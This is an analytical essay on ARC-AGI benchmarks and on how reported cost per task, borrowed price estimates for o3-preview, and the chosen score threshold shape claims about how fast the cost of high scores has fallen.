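# The falling cost of high ARC-AGI scores as evidence for AI timelines

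## What the ARC-AGI tests measure and why cost is reported with the score

ARC-AGI is a family of three tests that measure how well a machine solves problems unlike any it has seen before. François Chollet proposed the first in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that he and Mike Knoop founded in April 2024, now runs the series and checks the scores of commercial AI models. Machines did badly on the first test for about five years. In December 2024, an early version of OpenAI's o3 model reached 88%, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), at a cost of thousands of dollars per task. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, puts the cost of a slightly better score one year later at about $12 per task, some 390 times less.

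When a machine first solves unfamiliar problems at great expense, it proves that this is possible, but not when people will be able to afford to use the ability widely. Forecasters of AI progress would like to infer that date from the later fall in price. Whether they can depends on what solving a task demonstrates and what the money pays for.

### From grid puzzles to games

Vahdati and colleagues reproduce a typical ARC-AGI-1 task. The solver sees two pairs of coloured grids. In each pair, the input grid contains red line segments, and the output grid has cyan diamonds drawn symmetrically about those segments. The solver has to work out, without a written rule, that the red segments are axes of reflection, and then draw the diamonds on a new input grid with a different arrangement of segments. Other tasks ask the solver to find the shape that occurs most often, or to slide a red object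 until it touches a blue one.

A person sees the grids as colours, while a language model receives them as arrays of integers and returns an array as its answer. The solver must choose the height and width of the output, up to 30 by 30 cells, and fill in every cell. An attempt fails if any cell is wrong. The solver gets two attempts per test grid (Chollet originally allowed three, to allow for ambiguous tasks and accidental errors). Each task follows its own rule, so practice on one should help little with the next. The tasks require no language or facts about the world, only what developmental psychologists call core knowledge, which children have before they start school. This includes the ideas that objects persist and that small collections can be counted.

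In March 2025 the foundation released ARC-AGI-2, which has the same format but harder rules. ARC Prize (2025) identified three things that models of the time could not handle: symbols that stand for something beyond their shape, several rules that interact, and rules that change with the context. The foundation also dropped tasks that a program could solve by trying huge numbers of candidate rules. Over 400 members of the public tried the new tasks, and the foundation kept for evaluation only those that at least two people had solved within two attempts. An average ARC-AGI-2 task takes a person about 300 seconds, compared with about 30 for ARC-AGI-1 (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The system that won the 2024 contest for a team called the ARChitects scored 53.5% on ARC-AGI-1 but 3% on ARC-AGI-2.

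ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with turn-based games. Each game runs on a 64-by-64 grid in 16 colours and has several levels. The player receives no instructions or stated goal. It has at most five keys, an undo and a click on a cell, and must try them to find out what they do and what counts as winning.

The meaning of the score changed as well. On the grid puzzles it is the share of tasks solved. On the games the foundation compares, level by level, the number of actions that the machine took with the number that a good human player needed on first contact:

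level score = (human actions ÷ machine actions)²

On ARC-AGI-3, a machine that takes 20 actions where the human took 10 earns 25% for the level, and one that takes 100 earns 1%. A cap keeps a machine from gaining much by using fewer actions than the human, and later levels count more than early ones. So 30% on ARC-AGI-3 isn't comparable to 30% on ARC-AGI-1, and nobody can extend a cost curve from one test to the other. Only moves in the game count as actions. A model can generate any amount of text between moves without losing points, so the expense of working out a good move adds to the bill but doesn't lower the score.

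### Public, Semi-Private and competition sets

Each test has some tasks that anyone can download and others that the foundation withholds. ARC-AGI-2 has 1,000 public training tasks and three evaluation sets of 120 tasks each, called Public, Semi-Private and Private. The foundation uses the Semi-Private set to test commercial models. These run on their makers' servers, so the foundation has to send the tasks to those companies. ARC Prize requires the companies to retain no data but concedes that some leakage may occur over time. The Private set, which only a few trusted parties can access, is used to score the annual contest on Kaggle, a data-science competition platform. Contest entries run without internet access, which excludes models that companies offer only through their own servers. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and two hidden sets of 55 games each.

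A result on one set does not carry over to another, because developers can train on the public tasks or tune their software to them, and because the sets differ in difficulty. On ARC-AGI-1, the public tasks are easier than the Semi-Private ones. When ARC Prize verifies an outside submission, it accepts a gap between public and Semi-Private scores of up to 10 percentage points on ARC-AGI-1, 3 on ARC-AGI-2, and 15 on ARC-AGI-3. Its testing policy describes the public ARC-AGI-3 games as harder than the Semi-Private ones, but its *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes them as materially easier.

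A ten-point difference in scores between task sets can distort a record of prices. Suppose a system scores 85% on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks for a few cents but might score only 75% on the Semi-Private set. If its cost were compared with that of an older system that scored 85% on the Semi-Private set, some of the apparent fall in cost would come from easier tasks rather than cheaper computing. Contest results are even harder to compare, because Kaggle entries and commercial models face different tasks, run on different hardware and have different spending limits.

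### Efficiency in Chollet's sense and in dollars

Chollet built the first test around a definition. Skill alone, he argued, proves little about intelligence, because a developer can buy skill with enough training data or enough built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at tasks that it does not know beforehand. Schematically, each task contributes

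skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

and a system's intelligence is the average of these contributions over a range of tasks, weighted by how much each task matters.

The terms other than skill are defined in relation to the shortest computer program that solves the task. Priors are the share of that program the system already supplies at the start. Experience is the relevant new information the system takes in while learning, measured on the same scale. Generalization difficulty is the share someone would still have to write if they had both the starting system and the simplest program that fits the training examples. Suppose the shortest program is 1,000 bits long and the starting system supplies 700 of them, so its priors are 0.7. A second system that starts with priors of 0.2 and reaches the same skill with the same experience is the more intelligent of the two.

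Chollet's measure of intelligence does not include money. He mentioned that one could also count computing, time, energy or risk, but left them out because he thought efficiency with information was more useful for research at that point. The dollar figure that the ARC Prize Foundation publishes today is closest to the computing efficiency he left out.

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-2, it announced that it would report a measure of efficiency with every score. It started with cost because cost allows the most direct comparison between people and machines. The foundation also did not want to count blind search as intelligence, since a search through possible rules would eventually solve the puzzles given unlimited resources. The human cost is a rough estimate. The foundation put it at $17 per task, based on show-up fees of $115 to $150 plus $5 for each solved task, so the figure largely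 reflects the cost of getting volunteers to attend. The foundation guessed that $2 to $5 would be nearer the true limit.

The dollar cost of a task can be a poor guide to efficiency in Chollet's sense. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes two entries from 2025 that illustrate this. CompressARC is a tiny network that starts from random values and learns from a single puzzle at a time, with no earlier training. It solved 20% of an ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set and needed about 20 minutes per puzzle on one consumer graphics card. It has hardly any priors and very little experience, so it is very efficient in Chollet's terms. NVARC, the winner of the 2025 contest, solved 24% of the Private ARC-AGI-2 tasks for $0.20 each, but its makers relied heavily on artificially generated puzzles for training. Vahdati and colleagues put the number of such examples behind the winning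 entries in the hundreds of thousands. The $0.20 excludes the cost of that preparation, and ARC Prize sets no limit on what a developer spends on training before the test begins.

A company can therefore spend heavily to prepare a model for similar puzzles, then sell its answers cheaply. The cost per task falls, but the gain may come entirely from the model's greater prior knowledge.

How much information went into a model matters less than it first seems for estimating when AI will be widely used, because a business that buys answers pays by the task regardless. But the low price may hold only for problems similar to those the developer prepared for. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a version of this concern, that a definition tied so closely to one class of puzzle ends up measuring aptitude for that class. *PotARCin* (2026) asks whether a model that solves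 an ARC-AGI-1 task has learned a rule it can reuse in closely related cases. In 2019, Chollet himself listed among the test's weaknesses that nobody had yet shown it to predict performance on anything else.

### Reading the ARC Prize chart

The foundation publishes its results as a scatter plot, with score on the vertical axis and cost per task on the horizontal axis. Cost per task is the amount charged, or estimated, for running the system on the test, divided by the number of tasks. The horizontal axis is logarithmic (Alberto, *OpenAI GPT-5.6*), so a tenfold fall in cost moves a point the same distance to the left whether the cost falls from $1,000 to $100 or from $1 to $0.10.

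Each line connects the points for one model at several reasoning settings, which control how much text the model generates before it answers. Companies bill for that text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one, and the number of tokens varies enormously. On one ARC-AGI-1 task, Chollet and colleagues counted 96 reasoning tokens for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 138,000 for Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode that reasons at greater length. The lines typically rise and then flatten because extra reasoning adds less and less to the score, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*.

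On ARC-AGI-3, a label also identifies the harness, which is the software that passes inputs to the model, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. The foundation uses a standard harness for all models and sometimes also uses a second one with features that the model's provider designed. Chollet accepts such differences "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

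The systems along the upper left edge of the points on the chart form the cost-performance frontier. For each of them, no other system is both cheaper and at least as accurate. Systems off the frontier are a poor buy, at least for these tasks.

A foundation rule, not a technological limit, sets the right-hand edge of the chart. ARC Prize caps a verified run at $10,000 and leaves more expensive systems off the plot. Over the 120 Semi-Private tasks of ARC-AGI-2, the cap works out to about $83 per task, which excludes a run at thousands of dollars per task, like the one of December 2024. The cap is not absolute, though. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, reports a run that cost $26,000. To limit the cost of running the games, the foundation also stops a machine on any level once it has used five times the human number of actions. By then, the squared formula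 would give the machine at most 4% for that level.

In 2025 ARC Prize gave each Kaggle submission about $50 of computing, double the previous year's allowance. That is roughly 42 cents for each of the 120 tasks, about 1/200 of what the cap on verified runs allows.

### Fixed-score cost and frontier cost

The same chart gives two different costs per task. The fixed-score cost is the lowest cost per task at which any system reaches a given score on a given test. The frontier cost is the cost per task of the system with the best score at a particular time. Four invented systems illustrate how much the two can differ.

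| System | Year | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 80% | $100 |
| B | 1 | 50% | $1 |
| C | 2 | 80% | $5 |
| D | 2 | 95% | $400 |

In year 1, system A is the cheapest way to score 80%, at $100. In year 2 it is system C, at $5, so the fixed-score cost at 80% has fallen by a factor of 20. Over the same year, the frontier cost has quadrupled, from $100 for A to $400 for D. A newspaper could accurately report either that AI has become 20 times cheaper or that the best AI costs four times as much.

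The change in fixed-score cost also depends on the score chosen. At 50% the cost has not changed, because no system in year 2 reaches that score for less than system B. Chollet argued in 2019 that efficiency must be compared at a fixed threshold of skill, since it makes little sense to compare the efficiency of systems that end up at very different levels. He was writing about experience, but his argument applies equally to dollars. Fixing the score also limits forecasting from prices, because there is no cost to record until some system reaches that score. The curve can therefore begin only after someone has paid for the expensive demonstration.

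## How a cost per task is calculated, and what the first o3 runs cost

In December 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation ran o3-preview, the early version of o3, twice on the 100 Semi-Private tasks of ARC-AGI-1. OpenAI set the number of independent attempts, or samples, per task at 6 for one run and 1,024 for the other.

The cost of such a run follows from the amount of text that the model generates:

cost per task = tokens used × price per token ÷ number of tasks

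ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) lists 33.5 million tokens for the smaller run and, in its latest revision, a price of $80 per million tokens. The total is $2,680, or about $27 for each of the 100 tasks.

| | Smaller run | Larger run |
|---|---|---|
| Samples per task | 6 | 1,024 |
| Tokens | 33.5 million | 5.7 billion |
| Cost of the whole run | $2,680 | $456,000 |
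| Cost per task | $27 | $4,560 |
| Minutes per task | 1.3 | 13.8 |
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |

### What the extra tokens bought

In both runs a single sample took about 56,000 tokens, so the larger run was essentially the smaller one repeated some 170 times. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024) came close to that token count by dividing a cost of about $5,000 per task, taken from the foundation's chart, by the per-token price of an earlier OpenAI model. The result was 80 million tokens per answer, which is far more than a model could write in one go but works out to about 78,000 for each of 1,024 samples. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's smartest model could cost up to $30,000 per task* quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the output at 137 pages per attempt and roughly an *Encyclopaedia Britannica* per task.

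The larger run used about 170 times as many tokens as the smaller one and scored 12 percentage points higher, a gain of about 1.6 points per doubling of tokens. The smaller run cost about $35 per solved task, while the dozen or so additional tasks that the larger run solved cost about $38,000 each. But the extra spending roughly halved the failure rate, from 24.3% to 12.5%, which would matter a great deal to a buyer for whom errors are expensive.

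It is less clear how much of the score came from a better model and how much from spending. OpenAI's previous model, o1, had reached 32% for less than $4 per task, according to Futurism. Ord objects in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* that nobody had run o1 and o3 at the same cost, so the chart can't be used to compare them directly.

The cost of a run isn't always proportional to the number of samples. On the 400 public tasks, the run with 6 samples used 111 million tokens and the run with 1,024 used 9.5 billion, only 86 times as many. ARC Prize does not explain why token use rose less than the number of samples. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, estimated that the larger run cost $1.15 million by multiplying the $6,677 then listed for the smaller one by the 172-fold difference in computation that ARC Prize had announced. But at the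 same price per token, 9.5 billion tokens come to about $570,000.

OpenAI had also trained o3-preview on 75% of the public training tasks. This broke no rules, since the foundation publishes those tasks for training. But when ARC Prize published the results, it had not tested a model without that training. The results therefore don't show what such a model would have scored, or how many more samples it would have needed to get the same score.

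The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored 41% on the Semi-Private tasks at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). OpenAI had not trained this version directly on ARC-AGI tasks, but this version could also process images, was adapted for chat, and had less computation available for each answer. Any of these changes could have lowered the score, so the result can't show how much training on ARC-AGI tasks helped the earlier o3.

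### Three prices for the same two runs

OpenAI never sold o3-preview, so every dollar figure for it borrows the price of another model. The foundation has borrowed three.

In December 2024, ARC Prize worked out its cost estimates with OpenAI. Its table gave no cost for the larger run because OpenAI had not settled on a price. Dividing the $6,677 that Willison recorded by 111 million tokens gives about $60 per million tokens, which Interconnects notes was OpenAI's price for o1's output.

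In March 2025 the foundation switched to the price of o1-pro, a version of o1 that does more computing per answer, and its cost estimates rose tenfold. Sherwood News' *OpenAI’s record-breaking test score might have cost $30,000 per puzzle* reported that the estimate for the larger run rose from about $3,400 per task to as much as $30,000. Mike Knoop defended the new price to TechCrunch by saying that o1-pro was closer to o3 in the computation it used, but he called it "still a proxy" (BusinessGhana, *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated*). Toby Ord (2025) remarked that when he complained about o3's cost, people assured him that the price would soon come down.

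In December 2025, ARC Prize adopted a third price, that of o3-pro, which OpenAI had by then put on sale. According to *OpenAI debuts o3-pro, an updated reasoning model*, o3-pro cost $20 per million input tokens and $80 per million output tokens. ARC Prize applied the $80 rate to all the tokens it had counted.

Applying each price to the token counts gives the following costs per task on the Semi-Private set.

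| Price borrowed from | Since | Per million tokens | Smaller run | Larger run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (apparently) | December 2024 | $60 | $20 | $3,420 |
| o1-pro | March 2025 | $600 | $201 | $34,200 |
| o3-pro | December 2025 | $80 | $27 | $4,560 |

The later fall in cost is therefore 7.5 times as large when measured from the March 2025 figure as from the current one.

The March 2025 figure was probably too high. Interconnects repeats a claim by the research firm SemiAnalysis that o1-pro generates several answers in parallel and returns the most common one. If o1-pro's higher price per token already covers that repetition, applying it to the tokens of all 1,024 samples counts the repetition twice. The o3-pro price has the same problem if o3-pro works the same way, but OpenAI has not disclosed its architecture. The o1 price may be too low. Interconnects guessed that the model underlying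 o3 was two to five times as large as o1's, and a larger model costs more to run per token. The current $4,560 is a reasonable middle estimate, but nobody outside OpenAI can say whether it is right to within a factor of two.

The choice of price affects whether the smaller run qualified for the public leaderboard. The rules at the time capped spending at $10,000 for 500 tasks, 400 of them public and 100 Semi-Private. At o1's price, the smaller run cost about $8,700 for all 500, and ARC Prize gave it first place. It would have exceeded the cap at o3-pro's price (about $11,600) or o1-pro's (about $87,000).

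Some sources also mix old and new prices. ARC Prize's table still lists the smaller public run at $66,772, or $167 per task, based on o1-pro pricing. At $80 per million tokens, it would be $8,880, or $22 per task. Data Phoenix, a news site, gave the repriced $200 per task for the smaller run but the old $3,400 for the larger one. It also reported that the larger run used 172 times the resources, which would put its cost at $34,400 per task.

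### What a list price leaves out

Even when a model is for sale, its list price shows only what a customer pays. The provider may earn a large profit on each token or sell below cost to win customers. ARC Prize's testing policy is to use public retail prices and not to estimate the provider's margin or costs. The formula also has no separate term for training costs, though a company may try to recover some of them through the price.

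List prices can also change suddenly. OpenAI cut the price of o3 by 80% when it launched o3-pro (*O3 is 80% cheaper and introducing o3-pro*, a thread on its user forum). A cut of that size divides the cost of an o3 run by five without changing the score or the number of tokens. On the foundation's chart, it would look like a technical improvement. Outsiders can't tell how much of such a cut comes from cheaper computing and how much from a lower profit margin.

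Many customers pay less than the list price. In April 2026, the price-tracking site LosClouds showed two discounts for o3. Customers paid half price for work submitted in batches, and they paid $0.50 per million tokens instead of $2.00 for input that OpenAI had already processed and stored. The stored-input discount would save little on a grid puzzle, since a reasoning model usually writes far more than it reads.

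For models that are not yet on sale, the foundation still has to use another model's prices. In its leaderboard notes, it labels some costs as provisional estimates based on the prices of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and it plans to retest once the model is released. The history of o3-preview suggests that such estimates can be off by several times.

Failed calls to a model distort both cost and score. ARC Prize marks a task as wrong if the model returns no answer. When ARC Prize tested the released o3 at its high reasoning setting, the model answered only 37 of the 100 Semi-Private tasks on ARC-AGI-1. It got 82% of those right, but earlier answers were more often correct, and wrong answers tended to use more tokens. An average cost over the 37 would have left out many of the hardest and most expensive tasks, so ARC Prize was right to keep the run off its leaderboard.

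### A system with two costs

Failed calls can also raise the cost of a run that finishes. In *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, Land (2026) describes a system he built from commercial models and ran on two sets of tasks. It collects up to 29 candidate solutions to each puzzle from models by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Some models work from text, some work from pictures of the grids, and others write a program to produce the answer. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then reads all the candidates together three times, and the system submits the two answers that come out best across the three readings.

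In the foundation's official run on the Semi-Private tasks of ARC-AGI-2, the system scored 72.9% at $38.99 per task. In Land's own run on the public tasks, it scored 76.1% at $19.69 per task. Land thinks unreliable access to the models probably explains the difference in cost. The official run took place while OpenAI's service was known to be unstable, and he believes repeated calls inflated its cost without contributing to the answers. Even in his cheaper run, only 2,216 of 14,106 calls to GPT-5.2 succeeded, and the rest hit usage limits, timed out or ended in server errors.

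This is an inference, because he could not inspect the logs of the official run, and the two runs differed in other ways. The foundation requires a no-retention mode for hidden tasks, which prevented GPT-5.2 from testing and correcting its programs as it wrote them, so it had to write each one in a single attempt. Land describes single attempts as much cheaper, so this change should have lowered the official cost.

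The tasks are another possible cause. The system stops early when its first eight candidates largely agree, which saves money on easy puzzles. On the easier ARC-AGI-1, it cost $11.40 per task in an official run. But in Land's public run, it stopped early on just 37 of 167 test grids. Without early stopping, it would have produced about a fifth more candidates, too few to double the cost unless the candidates were also much longer. Land's explanation is therefore plausible, though nobody has confirmed it.

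The foundation uses a single run for each result, so a week of unreliable service from one provider can stay on the chart as if it were a property of the system. For a buyer who has to use the same service, $38.99 may still be the more realistic figure. Land considers $19.69 a better guide to the computing his method needs.

### Dollars, tokens and computation

Dollars are the natural unit for someone choosing between systems. They can also be added up across models from different companies, as in Land's system, where a token from one model may cost several times as much as a token from another. But dollar costs change with business decisions as well as with technology.

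Token counts work better for comparing two runs of the same model. The larger o3-preview run used 170 times as many tokens as the smaller one, whether a million tokens cost $60, $80 or $600. The comparison fails between different models, because a large model does more arithmetic for each token than a small one. Customers also have to rely on the seller's count, since reasoning models generate text that customers pay for but do not see. In the forum thread on o3-pro, one user reported that OpenAI had billed 36 output tokens when only 26 had arrived. With o1-pro, the excess was 193 tokens.

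Computation, meaning the number of arithmetic operations, is the best unit for estimating how many chips or how much electricity a method would need if it were widely used, but outsiders can seldom calculate it. A common rule of thumb is two operations per token for each parameter, or adjustable number, that the model uses. The larger o3-preview run used 57 million tokens per task, which would take about 10¹⁹ operations if the model used 100 billion parameters, and ten times as many if it used a trillion. OpenAI has not published the parameter count. The foundation reported that the larger run took roughly 172 times as much computation as the smaller one, but gave no absolute amount for either.

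## How far the cost has fallen on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

In December 2024, the only system that had scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 cost an estimated $4,560 per task. By the end of July 2026, a slightly better score cost about $0.02 per task, a fall by a factor of 228,000 in 19 months. Other comparisons from the same results are also correct but give factors of 8, 390 and 1,300, so the size of the fall depends mostly on which two systems are compared.

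A fair comparison tracks the fixed-score cost, which is the price at each date of the cheapest system that reaches a minimum score chosen in advance. Systems that exceed the minimum also count, since a buyer loses nothing by getting a better score. All results must come from the same set of tasks, here the Semi-Private set. ARC Prize reported that the winner of its 2025 contest scored 24% for $0.20 per task, but the comparison excludes this result because the system ran on the Private set.

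### Verified results by date

Most of the costs up to February 2026 come from Vahdati and colleagues, who took them from ARC Prize's leaderboard. *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3*, a news article on the launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, gives the ARC-AGI-1 costs of Claude Opus 4.5 and the Deep Think preview. The July 2026 figures come from ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* and describe an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. "Est." marks models that were not on sale when ARC Prize tested them.

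**ARC-AGI-1**

| Date | System | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3-preview, smaller run | 75.7% | $27 (est.) |
| December 2024 | o3-preview, larger run | 87.5% | $4,560 (est.) |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0% | $1.47 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Deep Think Preview | 87.5% | $44.26 (est.) |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Flash | 84.7% | $0.17 |
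| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.0% | $1.88 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 96.0% | $7.17 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | $0.52 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 95.0% | $0.73 |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | 89.0% | $0.02 |

Of these systems, only Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Flash are still on the cost-performance frontier. The higher-scoring one leads by nine points and costs 26 times as much. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% a week before the DeepSeek result. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives no dollar figure for the model but reports that it cost slightly more than earlier leaders.

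**ARC-AGI-2**

| Date | System | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o3 as released, medium setting | 2.9% | $2.52 |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | 52.9% | $1.90 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% | $15.72 |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Flash | 33.6% | $0.23 |
| Early 2026 | Land's combination of models | 72.9% | about $39 |
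| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.8% | $3.64 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% | $13.62 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 85.0% | $1.87 |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | 61.4% | $0.04 |

Results listed under the same model name do not always come from the same system. GPT-5.2 Pro ran at its highest reasoning setting on ARC-AGI-1 but one step lower on ARC-AGI-2. Vahdati and colleagues record Gemini 3 Deep Think scoring 45.1% at $77.16 on ARC-AGI-2 in 2025 and 84.6% at $13.62 a few months later.

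ARC Prize has verified many other models, and a cheaper one from the months in between would change the timing of the decline but not its total size.

### The claim of a 390-fold fall in one year

The most widely repeated figure is a 390-fold fall from the larger o3-preview run to GPT-5.2 Pro, which came out a year later. Both Vahdati and colleagues and *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3* give this figure, and the arithmetic is right ($4,560 ÷ $11.64 = 392). GPT-5.2 Pro had a list price of $168 per million output tokens, so $11.64 is roughly what a customer would have paid. But the $4,560 is the latest of three estimates, each based on the price of a model other than o3-preview.

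| Price borrowed for o3-preview | Larger run, per task | Fall to GPT-5.2 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | $3,420 | about 290-fold |
| o1-pro | $34,200 | about 2,900-fold |
| o3-pro | $4,560 | about 390-fold |

ARC Prize replaced the o1-pro price with the o3-pro price on 10 December 2025, within days of GPT-5.2's launch. If it had waited another month, the widely repeated figure for the fall in cost might have been 2,900-fold.

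GPT-5.2 Pro also scored 3 points higher than o3-preview, so the factor of 390 probably understates the fall in cost at exactly 87.5%. The size of the understatement depends on how steeply cost rises with score. Vahdati and colleagues found that, across systems with reported costs, a tenfold increase in cost went with about 15 more points. Between the two o3-preview runs, it went with only about 5. Three points would correspond to a 1.6-fold difference in cost at the first rate and a nearly fourfold difference at the second, so a version of GPT-5.2 Pro that scored exactly 87.5% might have been roughly 600 to 1,400 times cheaper than o3-preview. The simpler rule of counting any system above the minimum score leaves the figure at 390.

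### The missing year

Although the price fell 390-fold in a year, there was no series of ever cheaper products for most of 2025. The o3 that OpenAI released in April scored only 53% on ARC-AGI-1 at its medium setting. ARC Prize received only 93 of the 100 answers, but o3 would have scored 60% even if the missing seven had all been correct. The smaller o4-mini scored 42%. On ARC-AGI-2, the released o3 solved 1.9% of the tasks at its low setting, at $1.22 per task, and more than doubling the spending added only one percentage point.

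The December 2024 result showed what a model could do with resources that OpenAI did not then offer to customers, so its cost was not the starting price of a product.

Among the verified results above, Claude Opus 4.5 was the first model on sale to match the smaller run's 75.7%. It scored 80% at $1.47 in November 2025, eleven months after that run. Customers willing to assemble some software may have been able to match the run sooner. Vahdati and colleagues describe two systems from 2025 that make repeated calls to a language model. Berman's evolves written instructions for solving a puzzle and scored 79.6% at $8.42, while Pang's builds a library of reusable programs and scored 77.1% at $3.97.

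The larger run's 87.5% took only a month longer to match. Google's Deep Think preview equalled it at an estimated $44.26 but was not yet on sale. GPT-5.2 Pro, which customers could buy, passed it in December 2025. The larger run had cost 170 times as much as the smaller one, but customers waited about a year for an equivalent in both cases. Based on only two scores on one test, the cost of a first demonstration is a poor predictor of how long customers will have to wait.

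If only models on sale count, the price histories for both scores begin in late 2025. Over around eight months, the cost of scoring 75.7% fell from $1.47 to $0.02, or about 70-fold, and the cost of scoring 87.5% fell from $11.64 to $0.02, or about 580-fold.

### Annual decline factors

To compare falls over different periods, one can convert each into an annual rate:

annual decline factor = (starting cost ÷ final cost)^(1 ÷ years)

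ARC Prize published the o3-preview results on 20 December 2024 and dates the DeepSeek result 31 July 2026, 1.61 years later. For the larger run, the cost fell by a factor of 228,000 over that period, or about 2,100 per year. The smaller run gives a much lower rate, and using any of the three borrowed prices also changes the rate.

| Starting point | Starting cost | Total fall to $0.02 | Annual decline factor |
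|---|---|---|---|
| Larger run, o1 price | $3,420 | 171,000 | 1,800 |
| Larger run, o3-pro price | $4,560 | 228,000 | 2,100 |
| Larger run, o1-pro price | $34,200 | 1,710,000 | 7,400 |
| Smaller run, o1 price | $20 | 1,000 | 73 |
| Smaller run, o3-pro price | $27 | 1,300 | 88 |
| Smaller run, o1-pro price | $201 | 10,000 | 310 |

Rounding also adds some uncertainty, because a published cost of $0.02 could be anything from 1.5 to 2.5 cents. The annual factor could therefore be between about 1,850 and 2,550 for the larger run, and between about 76 and 105 for the smaller one. This uncertainty is small compared with the effect of the choice of price, which can change the rate about fourfold, or the choice of run, which changes it 24-fold.

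The cost of scoring 87.5% fell by a factor of 2,100, while the cost of scoring 75.7% fell by a factor of about 90. Both figures are valid, but the larger one is a less reliable basis for projecting future declines because it includes a one-time saving. OpenAI had gained the last 12 points by repeating the smaller run about 170 times, and that expense disappeared once a better model could earn those points in an ordinary run.

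The lower figure, 90-fold a year, by contrast probably understates somewhat how fast the cost of scoring 75.7% has fallen, because it compares the smaller run with a DeepSeek run that scored much higher, at 89.0%. ARC Prize found that the same DeepSeek model still scored 84.0% at its low reasoning setting. ARC Prize's summary doesn't include the cost of that setting, but it is presumably lower.

### How the minimum score changes the result

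A single annual factor also leaves out that the cost fell at different rates before and after December 2025. How the rate changed depends on the score.

| Minimum score on ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | December 2025 | July 2026 | Fall in the first year | Fall in the next seven months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75.7% | $27 | $0.17 | $0.02 | 160-fold | 8-fold |
| 80% | $4,560 | $0.17 | $0.02 | 27,000-fold | 8-fold |
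| 87.5% | $4,560 | $11.64 | $0.02 | 390-fold | 580-fold |

The cost of scoring 75.7% fell mostly in the first year and then more slowly, even allowing for the shorter second period. The cost of scoring 87.5% fell more in the seven months after December 2025 than in the year before. In mid-2026, whether the decline appeared to be speeding up therefore depended on which score was used.

The 27,000-fold fall at 80% is largely due to which sample counts OpenAI tested. It ran o3-preview with only 6 and 1,024 samples per task. The 6-sample run scored below 80%, so the 1,024-sample run was the cheapest that qualified. If the score rose evenly with each doubling of samples, about 40 samples would have been enough, at roughly $170 per task. The fall in the first year would then have been about 1,000-fold. Early in a price record, when few systems have comparable scores, gaps between tested settings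 can easily affect the measured fall more than real changes in cost do.

Small differences in score matter for the same reason. If the minimum were 90% instead of 87.5%, DeepSeek's 89.0% would miss it by one point, and the cheapest qualifying system in July 2026 would be Gemini 3.1 Pro at $0.52. The fall in cost since December 2025 would then be 22-fold instead of 580-fold. With 100 tasks in the set, the standard error of a score near 89% is about 3 points, so a different selection of equally hard tasks could easily have put DeepSeek above 90% or below 87.5%.

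### The same factor on ARC-AGI-2

The cost per task on ARC-AGI-2 seems to have fallen by the same famous factor of about 390, but faster. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 54.2% for $15.72 per task in December 2025, and less than eight months later DeepSeek scored 61.4% for $0.04. Allowing for rounding, the cost fell by a factor of between 350 and 450. A 390-fold fall over that period would be about 12,000-fold per year.

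But the 390-fold fall is measured from an unusually expensive model, GPT-5.2 Pro. In the same month, GPT-5.2 Thinking, a cheaper version, scored 52.9% for $1.90, according to *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3*. GPT-5.2 Pro cost eight times as much and scored 1.3 points higher, a difference of fewer than two of the 120 tasks and well within the margin of error. If the minimum score is set at 50%, so that GPT-5.2 Thinking counts, the cost fell about 48-fold by July 2026. That is still remarkable for eight months, and it is a much better guide to how prices changed than the 390-fold figure.

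The size of the drop on ARC-AGI-2 depends on the minimum score chosen. At 33%, the cost fell about sixfold, from Gemini 3 Flash's $0.23 to DeepSeek's $0.04. The true drop is probably larger, since DeepSeek scored 46.0% even at its low setting. At 72.9%, the score of Land's combination of models, the cost fell 21-fold within a few months, from about $39 to GPT-5.5's $1.87. This comparison excludes DeepSeek, which doesn't reach that score.

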